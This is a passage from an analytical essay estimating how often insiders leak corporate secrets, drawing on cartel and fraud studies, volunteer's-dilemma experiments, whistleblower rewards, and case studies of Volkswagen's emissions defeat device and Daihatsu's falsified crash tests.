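This work is mainly useful for correcting selection bias in estimates of p. It gives a share of frauds but no yearly rate or count of the people who knew, and it doesn't establish how many of the revealed frauds came out because an insider talked. An earlier study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), examined reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that detection depended more on employees, journalists and industry regulators than on investors, auditors and the main financial regulator. People were significantly more likely to blow the whistle if they had access to information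 or stood to gain money by it.

### The yearly risk of running a cartel

Research on cartels provides yearly detection rates. A cartel is a secret agreement between competing companies, for instance to fix prices, so it always has insiders in more than one firm. Economists have estimated the risk of detection from how long known cartels lasted. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* explains that if most known cartels were short-lived, the chance of detection should be high.

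Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, applied this idea to cases that the US Department of Justice brought between 1961 and 1988. Using a "birth and death" model, in which new cartels form and existing ones end at random, they concluded that a price-fixing cartel's chance of a federal indictment in a given year was at most 13% to 17%. Combe and co-authors (2008) arrived at about 13% for 86 cartels that the European Commission convicted between 1969 and 2007.

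The words "at most" matter because cartels also collapse on their own when their members quarrel or undercut each other. Suppose cartels collapse at a rate of 10% a year and the authorities catch them at a rate of 5%. Because either event ends a cartel, the ones the authorities catch will have lasted about as long as if they had faced a single risk of 15% a year. Researchers can estimate the combined rate from these durations, but not how much of it is due to the authorities.

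Selection bias can also return if some cartels hide better than others. For example, half of all cartels might be careless, with a 20% yearly rate of detection, and half careful, with a 2% rate. If both kinds collapse at a rate of 10% a year, the authorities will eventually catch two-thirds of the careless cartels but only a sixth of the careful ones, so four-fifths of the cartels in their files will be careless.

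These rates are per cartel, and the studies don't include the head counts needed to convert them to rates per person. If 20 people knew about a typical cartel, and every indictment began with one of them talking, p would be at most 0.7% to 0.9% a year. But some cases begin with a suspicious customer, and others with a member firm that confesses in return for leniency. Even at 17% a year, a cartel has a 39% chance of going five years without an indictment.

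### Employees who steal from their employers

The largest collection of cases comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), whose members report on frauds they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, mostly of people stealing from or otherwise cheating their employers. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third lasted six months or less, and 5% lasted more than five years. Frauds involving false financial statements, which are closer to what the smoke-alarm firm did, lasted a median of 24 months.

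Tips led to 43% of the detections, almost three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips led to roughly a quarter of all detections, or somewhat more if some of the anonymous tips also came from employees. Confessions accounted for only about 1% of detections. This fits Dentith's observation about the three scandals that people around the perpetrators often reveal a fraud, though the perpetrators themselves seldom do.

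The median fraud lasted 12 months whether it had one perpetrator, two, or three or more. If extra insiders made a secret more fragile, frauds with more perpetrators should have ended sooner. The larger groups also stole far more, which one might expect to attract attention. The median loss was $324,000 for three or more perpetrators and $55,000 for one.

This result is weaker evidence against the idea that numbers matter than it seems. Half of these frauds came to light within a year, which corresponds to a hazard of about 0.69 a year, most of it from audits, managers and colleagues. If each perpetrator added a leak rate of 1% a year, two more perpetrators would raise the hazard to 0.71 and shorten the median by about ten days, which is too little to show in figures given in whole months. The groups also differ in other ways, since several people working together can get around controls that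 would stop one person. The result does count against a leak rate as high as 10% or 20% a year per perpetrator, unless the advantages of working together cancel it out.

The perpetrators' rank made a much bigger difference than their number. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, those by managers 14, and those by owners and executives 23. Having a way to report fraud also seems to matter. The median was 11 months in organizations with a hotline or similar channel and 17 months in those without, although organizations that set up hotlines may be better run in other respects.

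These figures should be applied with caution to secrets that an organization keeps as a matter of policy, for two reasons. First, the collection includes only frauds that somebody detected, so the typical fraud may last longer than 12 months. Second, the employer is usually the victim, so it wants to hear about the fraud. Whistleblowers who bypassed the formal channels most often told their direct supervisor, but at a firm that forges its own safety tests, the supervisor may have ordered the forgery.

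### A plausible range for p

Combining these sources gives a rough rate per insider. A median duration of 24 months for financial-statement fraud implies that such frauds end at a rate of about 0.35 a year. If only a third are detected, as Dyck and colleagues estimate for corporate fraud, and the rest stop quietly, the detection rate is about 0.12 a year. If employees' tips account for a quarter of detections, they expose about 3% of frauds each year. Divided among 12 insiders, as at the smoke-alarm firm, this is roughly 0.2% per insider per year.

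The calculation mixes different kinds of fraud in different countries and assumes 12 insiders. Still, the result is close to the 0.41% for the FBI's hair analysts and the ceiling of 0.7% to 0.9% for a cartel with 20 insiders. For ordinary wrongdoing in organizations, p between 0.1% and 1% seems reasonable. That is hundreds or thousands of times the value that Grimes used, mainly because it counts only people who know the secret. With 50 insiders, the chance that a leak exposes the secret within five years is then between 22% and 92%. The range is wide, but it rules out both near-certain safety and the idea that somebody always talks within months.

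The leak rate for state secrets may well fall below this range, because governments vet the people who keep them and can imprison those who talk. Dividing the number of caught leakers by the number of people with security clearances would give a poor estimate of this rate, because most people with a clearance know nothing about any particular secret, and the count omits leakers who got away. The estimates from the three scandals contain both of these errors.

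The table lists the rates and the conditions they depend on. The per-person rates include only leaks that led to exposure, so the chance that an insider tells anyone at all must be higher.

| Evidence | Rate | Counted per | Conditional on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three scandals, whole staffs (Grimes) | 0.0004% to 0.025% a year | Employee | The secret came out, and the entire staff knew |
| FBI scandal, hair analysts only | 0.41% a year | Analyst | The secret came out after six years, and only 28 people knew |
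| US cartels (Bryant and Eckard) | At most 13% to 17% a year | Cartel | Durations of cartels that prosecutors caught |
| European cartels (Combe and co-authors) | About 13% a year | Cartel | Durations of cartels that the Commission convicted |
| Large US companies (Dyck and colleagues) | At most about 33%, not a yearly rate | Fraud | Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than others |
| Workplace fraud (ACFE) | Half within 12 months | Fraud | Somebody detected the fraud, usually on the victim's behalf |
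| False accounts, combined estimate | About 12% a year | Fraud | A third of frauds end in detection, at a constant hazard |
| False accounts, employees' tips only | About 0.2% a year | Insider | As above, with 12 insiders and a quarter of detections from employees |

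## When one insider's silence depends on the others

The estimates of p so far assume that each insider decides alone. But a clerk at the smoke-alarm firm who wants the forged tests exposed may keep quiet because she expects one of the engineers to report them, while the engineers expect her to do it. If people reason this way, p falls as the number of insiders rises, and a secret known to fifty people may be no more likely to leak than one known to ten.

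### Waiting for someone else to report

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed a game with this structure, in which one volunteer can provide a benefit for a whole group. He linked it to "diffusion of responsibility", the psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less in an emergency when others could act instead.

When the game is applied to a secret, each of N insiders decides whether to report the secret without knowing what the others will do. If at least one reports, everyone gains b, but anyone who reports loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody reports, everyone gets nothing.

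A lone insider would report, since b − c is positive. With two or more, each would prefer that someone else did it. They could solve this by appointing one person to report, but insiders who dare not discuss the secret cannot agree on whom. That leaves the mixed equilibrium, in which each insider reports with the same probability q and nobody could do better by changing only their own choice.

To find q, compare the two options. An insider who reports gets b − c for certain. An insider who keeps quiet gets b if at least one of the other N − 1 reports, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − q)^(N−1). Insiders will leave the decision to chance only if both options are worth the same:

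b − c = b × [1 − (1 − q)^(N−1)].

This simplifies to (1 − q)^(N−1) = c/b, so each insider keeps quiet with probability (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The probability that all N keep quiet is that number raised to the power N:

P(nobody reports) = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

The table shows the results when the loss from reporting is half the benefit, except in the last column, where it is a tenth.

| Insiders | Chance that a given insider reports (c/b = 0.5) | Chance that someone reports (c/b = 0.5) | Chance that someone reports (c/b = 0.1) |
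|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 99% |
| 5 | 16% | 58% | 94% |
| 12 | 6.1% | 53% | 92% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 51% | 90% |

If insiders act independently, doubling their number doubles the hazard of a leak. When their choices depend on each other, each person's chance of reporting falls slightly faster than the group grows, so extra insiders make the secret a little safer. But however large the group, the chance that someone reports never drops below 1 − c/b, where c is the cost of reporting and b is the benefit. The cost of reporting matters much more than the number of insiders. With 50 insiders, cutting the cost from half the benefit to a tenth raises the chance of a report from 51% to 90%.

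The game applies only to insiders who want the secret out but would rather someone else reported it. This excludes the two managers who had the alarm tests forged, because they don't want it out. It also excludes any engineer who would lose more by reporting than he would gain from the secret coming out, since he would keep quiet even if nobody else knew. If ten of the firm's twelve insiders are too loyal or too frightened to consider reporting, N is 2. The game also assumes that the players know how many of them there are and that one report is enough to expose the secret.

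### Larger groups in the laboratory

Experiments support the theory's prediction about individuals better than its prediction about groups. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), people played 20 rounds in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer, the opposite of what it predicts. The result fits a version of the theory that adds some randomness to people's choices.

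*Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) tested something closer to reporting a wrongdoer. In the experiment, which had 252 students, one player could steal 50 units of money from each of two or five others. Any victim could then pay 25 units to recover everyone's money. Because this cost half of what each victim would get back, the theory predicts that victims will recover the money 75% of the time in pairs and 58% of the time in groups of five.

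Individual victims acted 47% of the time in pairs and 24% of the time in groups of five, but the larger groups were no less likely to recover the money. At those rates, someone would act about 72% of the time in a pair and 75% in a group of five. If members of groups of five had acted as often as members of pairs, someone would have acted 96% of the time. So people in larger groups did leave it to each other to act, but only enough to offset the effect of having more people who could act.

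The students did better when acting cost one victim 25 units and the others 35. The others then mostly left the job to that person, who acted 88% of the time in pairs and 73% in groups of five. The gap between pairs and groups of five narrowed as the students gained experience. Insiders in a real organization also seldom have the same amount to lose by speaking up. An engineer about to retire risks less than one with a mortgage and thirty years of work ahead.

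Much larger groups depart even further from the theory. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had more than 600 people play a single round. Each member of a group received €10 if anyone in it volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 or €8. At the lower cost, 31% volunteered in groups of 3, 20% in groups of 15, 23% in a group of 39 and 21% in a group of 103. The theory predicts less than 1% for the largest group. All 16 groups with 15 or more members had at least one volunteer, but a third of the groups of three had none, even at the lower cost.

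*Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) found the same indifference to numbers in a real online job. The researchers paid more than 2,000 people to check online comments for hate speech, then asked for volunteers to check 30 more. A single volunteer was enough to earn the whole team a bonus. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Team size did matter in a further experiment, where workers were told that the extra work had no purpose beyond the money. An insider who thinks faulty smoke alarms will kill people may likewise care less about how many others could report the fault.

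*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) likewise reports that experiments confirm individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but typically don't find that larger groups fail more often. One likely reason is that people differ. In Campos-Mercade's experiment (*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, 2020), a victim lost a point every second, for up to 20 seconds, until a bystander gave up four points to stop the loss.

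| Bystanders | Chose to help at once | Chose never to help | Victims who got help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 18% | 29% | 93% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% | 98% |

Most bystanders in larger groups waited, apparently hoping that someone else would help. About 30% of the subjects did not help in any group. If the only bystander was one of them, the victim got no help, but a group of four was unlikely to consist entirely of such people.

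In a separate paper, Campos-Mercade (2020) proposes that one person alone is more likely than a group to produce a good outcome if most people would do the right thing, and less likely if most would not. At leak rates of 1% a year or less, nearly all insiders keep quiet, so by this rule a larger group of insiders should put the secret at greater risk.

The subjects in these experiments risked a few euros or a few minutes' work, and nobody could fire or prosecute them for volunteering, so the results can't show how often insiders talk. But they suggest that people respond to group size less than the theory predicts, and that the risk of a leak probably rises with the number of insiders, but less than proportionally.

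### Guilt, pay and fear

Free-riding can't explain why colleagues fail to support a report that someone has already made. A test engineer who confirms the clerk's letter to the regulator will have to explain why he signed the false results. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models this problem in Britain's National Health Service, where public inquiries over three decades have found that hospitals ignored warnings and punished the staff who gave them.

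In Ercole's model, colleagues learn of a report and decide whether to back it. They do so only if the violation seems more severe than a cutoff θ*:

θ* = [k + φH + D × s/(1 − s)] / B.

Here k is the direct burden of giving evidence, and φH is the harm a witness suffers because testifying draws attention to the witness's own conduct. The variable s is the share of colleagues whose support would persuade the managers. D is how much better off a colleague is for having stayed silent if the managers dismiss the report, and B is the credit for supporting a report that the managers accept.

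Each colleague's decision depends on the others' through the term s/(1 − s), where s is the share of staff who must back the report before managers will listen. If s is one-half, the term equals 1. If s is four-fifths, it equals 4, and the fear of ending up on the losing side counts four times as much. Protecting the original reporter's job changes none of the terms in the formula, and Ercole concludes that such protection can produce more reports without making managers any more likely to accept them. This is a theory illustrated with cases, and the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

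Colleagues also depend on the same firm for their pay. If the alarm firm goes bankrupt after a recall, the innocent employees lose their jobs along with the guilty ones. So even an insider who would like the truth to come out has a reason to protect the firm, and colleagues have a reason to talk a potential whistleblower out of speaking up. Dyck and colleagues point out in their 2009 study that a law against firing whistleblowers is useless to someone whose employer no longer exists.

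When an organization retaliates against one insider, the others can see what could happen to them if they talk. Dyck and colleagues studied employees who had revealed corporate fraud and found that more than a third had concealed their identity. In 82% of the cases that named the employee, there was an allegation that the person had been fired, had quit under duress or had been given significantly different duties. These employees had decided that speaking up was worth it, so those who kept quiet may have expected worse. According to Ercole, executives at the Countess of Chester Hospital made consultants who had raised the alarm about deaths of newborn babies apologise in writing to the nurse they had reported.

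Insiders may also take each other's silence for approval, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Suppose a new clerk at the alarm firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the way the firm reports test results is seriously wrong. She assumes that if it were, each of her 11 fellow insiders would have had a 10% chance of objecting openly. None has, so her estimate should fall to 24%. With 49 silent colleagues, it would fall below 1%.

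She is wrong to treat their silence as 11 separate judgments. If they all fear the same manager, or all look to each other for guidance, she learns little more from the silence of 11 people than from the silence of one. The members of a large group can therefore reassure each other by staying silent, even though each has private doubts.

### When one disclosure sets off others

The same links can also encourage insiders to speak. Once one has spoken, the others can no longer take silence for approval. Someone in authority may already be listening, and the firm will find it harder to single out the second person who talks. In Ercole's model, too, backing a report becomes more attractive as the managers become more likely to accept it.

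Some experimental evidence supports this. Hillenbrand and colleagues found that online workers were more likely to volunteer if they thought a teammate would. In Diekmann's game, the same belief is a reason not to volunteer. Hillenbrand's team suggests that people may not want to look selfish when they expect others to help.

This effect can greatly shorten the wait for a second leak, though it doesn't bring the first any sooner. Suppose each of the firm's twelve insiders has a leak rate of 1% a year. After the first leak, it would take about nine years on average for one of the other eleven to leak. If the first leak raises their rates to 30% a year, the average wait falls to less than four months. A single leak is often not enough to expose a secret, so the second may matter more.

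Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with starting the Enron scandal, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. They found other cases in which an insider's disclosure sped up a scandal that someone else had already started. Counting every insider who eventually talks would therefore overstate how many would have talked first.

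### Rewards and amnesties

In Diekmann's game, a reward r for each person who reports lowers the cost of reporting from c to c − r. With 50 insiders and a cost equal to half the benefit, a reward that covers half the cost raises the chance of a report from 51% to 76%. If the reward exceeds the cost, every insider should report, no matter how many others know. If the reward is large enough, insiders may report even if they don't care whether the secret comes out.

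An amnesty for only the first person to confess changes the volunteer's dilemma more radically. It turns an insider's best outcome, that somebody else reports, into the worst one, because the person who waited is punished.

Suppose each firm in a cartel expects $20 million in further profit if the cartel survives, and a $100 million fine if another member confesses first. A firm that confesses first gives up the profit but avoids the fine. If r now stands for the chance that another member confesses, silence is worth 20 × (1 − r) − 100 × r million dollars, which is negative when r is above one-sixth, or about 17%. If each partner has a 5% chance of confessing, a firm with three partners faces a 14% risk and should keep quiet. With four partners, the risk is 19% and it should confess.

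Here, each insider is more likely to talk when there are more of them. The amnesty doesn't guarantee a confession, since a firm that fully trusts its partners can still keep quiet. But each firm has to worry about whether the others are worried, so a small suspicion can start a race to confess.

The US Department of Justice made its leniency programme for cartels much more generous in 1993. The number of cases that followed is not enough to tell whether the programme worked, because catching more cartels raises the number and deterring them lowers it. Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) therefore models how cartels behave and tests the model's predictions on every US cartel case over 20 years. The results are consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. But a comparable study of the European Commission's first programme, introduced in 1996, did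 not find that it made collusion harder.

Ercole proposes a similar amnesty for hospital staff who back up a colleague's report. It is meant to remove the φH term, so that witnesses could describe what happened without incriminating themselves.

The best evidence on cash rewards comes from American healthcare. Under the US False Claims Act, people who file a suit revealing a fraud against the government can claim 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. These suits recovered more than $9 billion from 1996 through 2005, according to *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*. The government pays for much of the country's healthcare, so healthcare employees often have a chance of a reward that employees elsewhere lack.

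Dyck and colleagues used this difference in their study of 216 alleged frauds at large companies. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds that the companies didn't disclose themselves, more than any other group. The share was 41% in healthcare and 14% in other industries. In three of the cases with a reward, the employees received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

The gap remained when the researchers accounted for healthcare being a regulated industry and for differences in companies' layers of management. They also checked whether rewards attract baseless accusations, and found that a smaller share of lawsuits was frivolous in healthcare than elsewhere. But the percentages imply only about nine healthcare cases in which an employee came forward. They are also shares of the frauds that came out, so part of the gap could exist because journalists, analysts and others detect less fraud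 in healthcare. The study supports the view that money brings insiders forward, but it can't be used to measure how much a reward raises p.

Legal protection had no such visible effect. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection for employees who report fraud, their share of detections fell from 18% to 13%. Auditors were detecting many more frauds by then, which would lower the employees' share even if just as many employees talked. But even when a law saves a whistleblower's job, it does little about hostile colleagues or a stalled career.

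Research by Heemin Lee of Baruch College, described in Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*, suggests that rewards can also prevent some frauds from starting. Managers have a reason not to order a forged test if they know that any of a dozen subordinates could get rich by reporting it.

Most insiders in the period that Dyck and colleagues studied had no such offer. A former trainee at the energy company Dynegy tried to profit from what he knew by betting against its shares, until he realized this would be insider trading. He then took his information to a short seller, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government. His only reward was a small consulting contract from the lawyer.

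## The Volkswagen emissions fraud

Volkswagen engineers began building software to cheat American emissions tests in 2006, and the company admitted it to regulators on 3 September 2015. As far as the public record shows, no insider told a regulator until fifteen days before the admission. Between 17 and about 100 people knew, so the case is a useful check on the leak rates estimated so far.

The fullest account is the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Volkswagen, signed in January 2017, which includes a Statement of Facts that the company accepted as true. The statement identifies the main supervisors only by letters, and all of them ranked below the management board, so it leaves open how much the board knew. Volkswagen also negotiated the text and had no reason to identify more culprits than prosecutors could prove.

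### The decision of 2006

Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, which was introducing much stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants. New cars had to comply fully by model year 2007. Several supervisors realized that the company could not design a diesel engine that met the limits and still attracted enough buyers. Engineers working under them instead wrote software to cheat on emissions tests.

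Regulators test a car's emissions in a laboratory by running it on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognized the sequence and switched the car to a mode that met the limits. On the road, the software used a mode with much weaker emissions controls, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. Software that does this is a *defeat device* under US law.

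The idea came from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary that already had such software. On 17 May 2006, a Volkswagen engineer described Audi's version in an email to colleagues in the engine development department. He warned that it was "pure" cycle-beating, meaning it served only to fool the test, and that they absolutely could not use it in the American cars.

That autumn, junior engineers objected to the software, with their supervisors' support, and took the matter to the head of the department. In November they explained to him how the software worked and what it was for. He decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught.

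The engineers were still arguing about the project a year later. In October 2007, after a contentious meeting, the next head of the department let it continue, although he knew that the cars could pass emissions tests only by cheating. Six weeks later he emailed colleagues photographs of himself with the governor of California at an event where he had promoted the cars as "green diesel".

Some insiders did not work for Volkswagen. Volkswagen owned half of IAV, an engineering company in Berlin, and was its largest customer. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen*, a web page about the prosecutions, IAV knew that the cars failed US standards and helped to design, test and install the software. IAV paid a $35 million penalty.

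Audi's engineers built a separate defeat device for a larger, three-litre engine. Those cars cleaned their exhaust with a urea solution, and the software injected less of it on the road than during emissions tests. Injecting enough on the road would have required a bigger tank, which would have taken space from the boot. Together, the two engines went into about 585,000 cars sold in the United States.

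### New managers learn the secret

In 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving cars in test mode on ordinary roads, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. To get the problem fixed, they had to explain it to people higher up. In July they met separately with the head of engine development, who had joined Volkswagen only the previous October, and with a supervisor in quality management. Each man told the engineers to destroy the document they had used to explain the software.

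The engineers then improved the defeat device. Nobody turns the steering wheel when a car is on rollers, so they made the software check the wheel's position as well. Some employees again expressed concern and asked their superiors for a decision, and the head of engine development approved the change in April 2013. Volkswagen used routine maintenance to add it to cars already on the road, and told customers and regulators that the update would improve the cars.

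Four of the people who ran the department between 2006 and 2015 knew about the cheating. The later ones had taken no part in the original decision and could have exposed the fraud when they took over and blamed a predecessor, but none of them did.

### Three cars and a portable test

Outside testing began to expose the fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on real roads. Two of the three vehicles the university's researchers tested were Volkswagens with the two-litre engine, and these emitted up to about 40 times the limit for laboratory tests. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014.

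The measurements revealed a problem but not its cause. The California Air Resources Board, working with the federal Environmental Protection Agency, ran more tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions. Volkswagen set up a task force to answer them. In April 2014, members of the task force gave the supervisor in quality management a presentation that included the fines the company might face if regulators found the defeat device. He and other supervisors decided to conceal the device while appearing to cooperate. In October, employees told the California officials that the discrepancies came from driving patterns and technical problems.

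The deception worked for well over a year. But Volkswagen needed the regulators' approval to sell each new model year, and they threatened to withhold it for 2016. On 18 August 2015, supervisors approved a script that would have continued the deception at a meeting in California the next day. At the meeting, one employee ignored the script and told the officials that some cars treated their emissions differently on rollers and on the road. According to the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*, this confirmed the wrongdoing to the authorities. On 3 September, the latest head of engine development formally admitted that the defeat device existed, but pretended that he had only just heard of it.

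Audi's secret lasted a little longer. In March 2015, Audi employees assured the Californian regulators that the three-litre cars did not have the same problem, and the regulators approved the new models the next day. On 2 November, two months after the first admission, Volkswagen still publicly denied that those engines contained forbidden software. Audi conceded on 19 November that they did.

The disclosure of 19 August was a leak, but it is poor evidence of how often insiders talk when nobody is asking. By then the regulators had their own measurements, and the person who spoke had good reason to think that the lie would soon fail anyway. The timing alone is only weak evidence that this pressure prompted the leak, because if the leak rate had been constant for the whole period, a single disclosure would still have had about a 15% chance of falling in the 17 months after the road tests.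 But given the threat to the 2016 models as well, the pressure very probably made a difference.

### How many people knew

The Statement of Facts describes six supervisors who knew about the fraud, besides the engineers who worked for them and those who objected. This contradicts the account of Michael Horn, Volkswagen's head in the United States, who blamed "a couple of software engineers" when the scandal broke, according to the BBC.

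A better low estimate of the number of insiders is 17, the number of employees Volkswagen had punished by January 2017. It had dismissed six, suspended eight and disciplined three others. Some of those dismissed may only have failed to supervise the people responsible, so 17 could be slightly too high. But it leaves out IAV's staff and probably many others, such as engineers who had retired or changed companies, so the real number was very likely larger.

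In late August 2015, in the last weeks of the fraud, a Volkswagen lawyer told engineers that the company would soon order them to preserve their documents, and suggested that they check what they had. Several understood this as advice to delete files before the order arrived. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi then deleted thousands of documents. That number is another clue to how many people knew of the fraud, because people who destroy evidence usually know there is something to hide. Some of the 40, however, may have learned of it only that month.

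The German prosecutions give a similar figure. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers. According to the news report *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025), the court still had open cases against 31 other defendants, as well as one against Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, who denies responsibility. That makes 36 people accused in one city. If none of them were among the 40 who deleted files, the total would be 76, and rounding up to 100 allows for people at the supplier and others who have not been charged. This count is deliberately high, because the two groups almost certainly overlap and some of the accused may be innocent.

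The courts will not settle how many insiders knew anytime soon. The four convictions are under appeal. According to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*, the last large trial, against six former managers and employees, opened on 24 November 2026, and hearings are scheduled until December 2028. Prosecutors accuse them, among other things, of knowing about the defeat device and failing to stop the company from making and selling the cars.

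Two larger numbers in the records would be misleading as counts of insiders. Between 30 and 40 employees attended a meeting on 15 September 2015 where the lawyer briefed them on the defeat device, but Volkswagen had already confessed by then, so their attendance doesn't show that they had kept the secret. One of the supervisors who knew was in charge of about 10,000 people in development, but counting them all would repeat Grimes's mistake of including everyone on the payroll.

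### What leak rate fits nine years of silence

About 9.3 years passed between the warning email of May 2006 and the admission of September 2015. The table shows the leak rates p at which the secret would have a 50% or a 5% chance of lasting that long under the independent-leak formula. As before, p excludes disclosures that went no further than a friend or a spouse.

| Insiders | Basis | Insider-years | p for a 50% chance of lasting | p for a 5% chance of lasting |
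|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Employees punished by January 2017 | 158 | 0.44% a year | 1.9% a year |
| 40 | Employees who deleted files | 372 | 0.19% a year | 0.8% a year |
| 100 | Deliberately high count | 930 | 0.07% a year | 0.3% a year |

The last column gives a rough upper limit on the leak rate, p. If 40 people knew, a rate above 0.8% would have given the secret less than a 5% chance of surviving, so a rate that high is hard to reconcile with how long it lasted. The estimates from other frauds and cartels suggested a p between 0.1% and 1%. The low end is consistent with the Volkswagen case, because it would have given 100 insiders a 39% chance of keeping quiet for the whole period. The high end is plausible only if few people knew. At 1% a year, the chance of the secret lasting would have been 20% with 17 insiders, about 2% with 40, and less than one in 10,000 with 100.

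There is no matching lower limit on the leak rate, p. Any rate below the ceiling, including zero, would explain why nobody talked, so a single secret that did not leak can show only that p was probably not high.

People study Volkswagen because its fraud was large and lasted so long. This selection bias makes the upper limit on p, each insider's chance of leaking in a given year, less reliable than it looks. If 20 companies had each started a similar scheme with 40 insiders, and p was 0.5%, about three of the schemes would have lasted 9.3 years without a leak, and people would have studied those three.

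Some of the 40 insiders learned the secret late. If the number of insiders grew steadily from 10 to 40, the total falls from 372 insider-years to about 233, and the upper limit on each insider's annual leak rate rises from 0.8% to 1.3%. Assuming that the insiders decided independently could cause a larger error. If all 40 followed five managers, there were only five separate decisions to stay silent, and each of those five could have had a leak rate as high as 6.4% a year. The records suggest that the engineers did follow their managers closely.

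### Why nobody told a regulator

The engineers spoke up inside the company. They warned each other in May 2006, objected to the head of the department that autumn, argued in 2007 and raised concerns again over the steering-wheel function. Each time, they took the problem to a superior and accepted the answer. The judge in Braunschweig, Christian Schütz, said that many people had developed the engines, dividing the work in a very hierarchical system. He added that others had played key roles and that prosecutors had not charged all of them.

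Hierarchy therefore explains much of the silence. An engineer who had objected and lost could tell himself that the decision now belonged to his boss. Complaining to managers also added insiders, because each manager who heard a complaint and did nothing then had a reason to keep the secret. The volunteer's dilemma, in which each insider waits for someone else to report, fits the early years less well, since several engineers did come forward together, though only within the company.

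It is not clear where else inside Volkswagen the engineers could have reported the fraud. Quality management would have been a natural choice, but one of its supervisors told them to destroy their document. The lawyer's advice in 2015 suggests that the legal department was no safer. The Michigan office that applied for American approvals was a possible route to the regulators, but the US Department of Justice later charged Oliver Schmidt, the office's general manager from 2012 to early 2015, over the fraud. Volkswagen reorganized its whistleblower system as part of its settlement, which suggests that the old one was inadequate. Even so, a better hotline might not have worked, because an employee who trusts the hotline still has to fear the colleagues whom a report would send to prison.

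Shared guilt must have made that fear worse over time. The court held that each of the four managers had taken part in organized fraud from the moment he knew about the software. By that standard, a manager who heard about it and carried on as before soon had as much to lose as the people who had told him. Volkswagen admitted that the employees who deleted files in 2015 did so to protect themselves as well as the company. Guilt is a weaker explanation for how the silence began. When the engineers objected in 2006, Volkswagen had not yet sold any of these cars in America, so they could have gone to a regulator without incriminating themselves.

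Speaking up late did not protect insiders from punishment either. One of the four managers convicted in 2025 was, according to *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre*, the first Volkswagen employee to admit the fraud to the American authorities. He still received a suspended sentence of one year and ten months. Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, received a far harsher sentence of four and a half years in prison, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). An insider considering a confession in 2014 could not have known that the sentences would differ, or by how much.

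Technical obscurity helps explain why others didn't find out, but it is a weaker explanation of why insiders kept quiet. The cheating took place in the engine-control software, where customers and mechanics would never see it, and Volkswagen knew every step of the regulators' test in advance. This kept most of the 10,000 people in development from becoming insiders, but the people who wrote the software understood what it did. If one of them had come forward, a regulator could have checked the claim unusually easily by measuring a car's exhaust on the road, as the researchers in West Virginia did without any tip.

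Insiders may also have believed that rival carmakers cheated, though the Statement of Facts contains no sign that anyone at Volkswagen defended the software this way. The belief is plausible, since the American arm of Fiat Chrysler pleaded guilty in 2022 to misleading US regulators about its own diesel cars. Such a belief would make cheating seem more normal, and would make whistleblowing seem to help competitors who were no better. But the engineer who wrote the May 2006 email clearly thought the software was unacceptable. Until better evidence appears, this explanation deserves less weight than the managers' decisions and the lack of anywhere safe to report them.

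### Daihatsu's crash tests

At Daihatsu, a Japanese maker of small cars owned by Toyota, the exposure did begin with an insider. In April 2023, after a whistleblower's report, the company admitted that it had altered the door linings of cars used in side-impact tests. The cars it sold lacked the alteration, so the tests did not show how those cars would behave in a crash. An independent committee then investigated the company's other tests. In December it reported 174 irregularities affecting 64 models, the oldest dating from 1989, and Daihatsu suspended shipments of every model it was making.

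Daihatsu's cheating lasted 34 years and Volkswagen's nine, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. Volkswagen had one project, which needed a growing number of people to build, approve and repair the same device. Daihatsu had many separate deceptions in different kinds of test, and someone who falsified one result need not have known about the others. The committee blamed Daihatsu's extremely tight development schedules, under which a failed test could delay a new car. Employees under that pressure might cheat on a single test without a general plan, and only the few people around them would know.

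A small group can keep a secret for a long time even if p is not especially low. If, for example, five people at a time knew about one kind of false test for all 34 years, they would have accumulated 170 insider-years, not counting people who had left. That is about as many as Volkswagen's 17 punished employees accumulated in 9.3 years.

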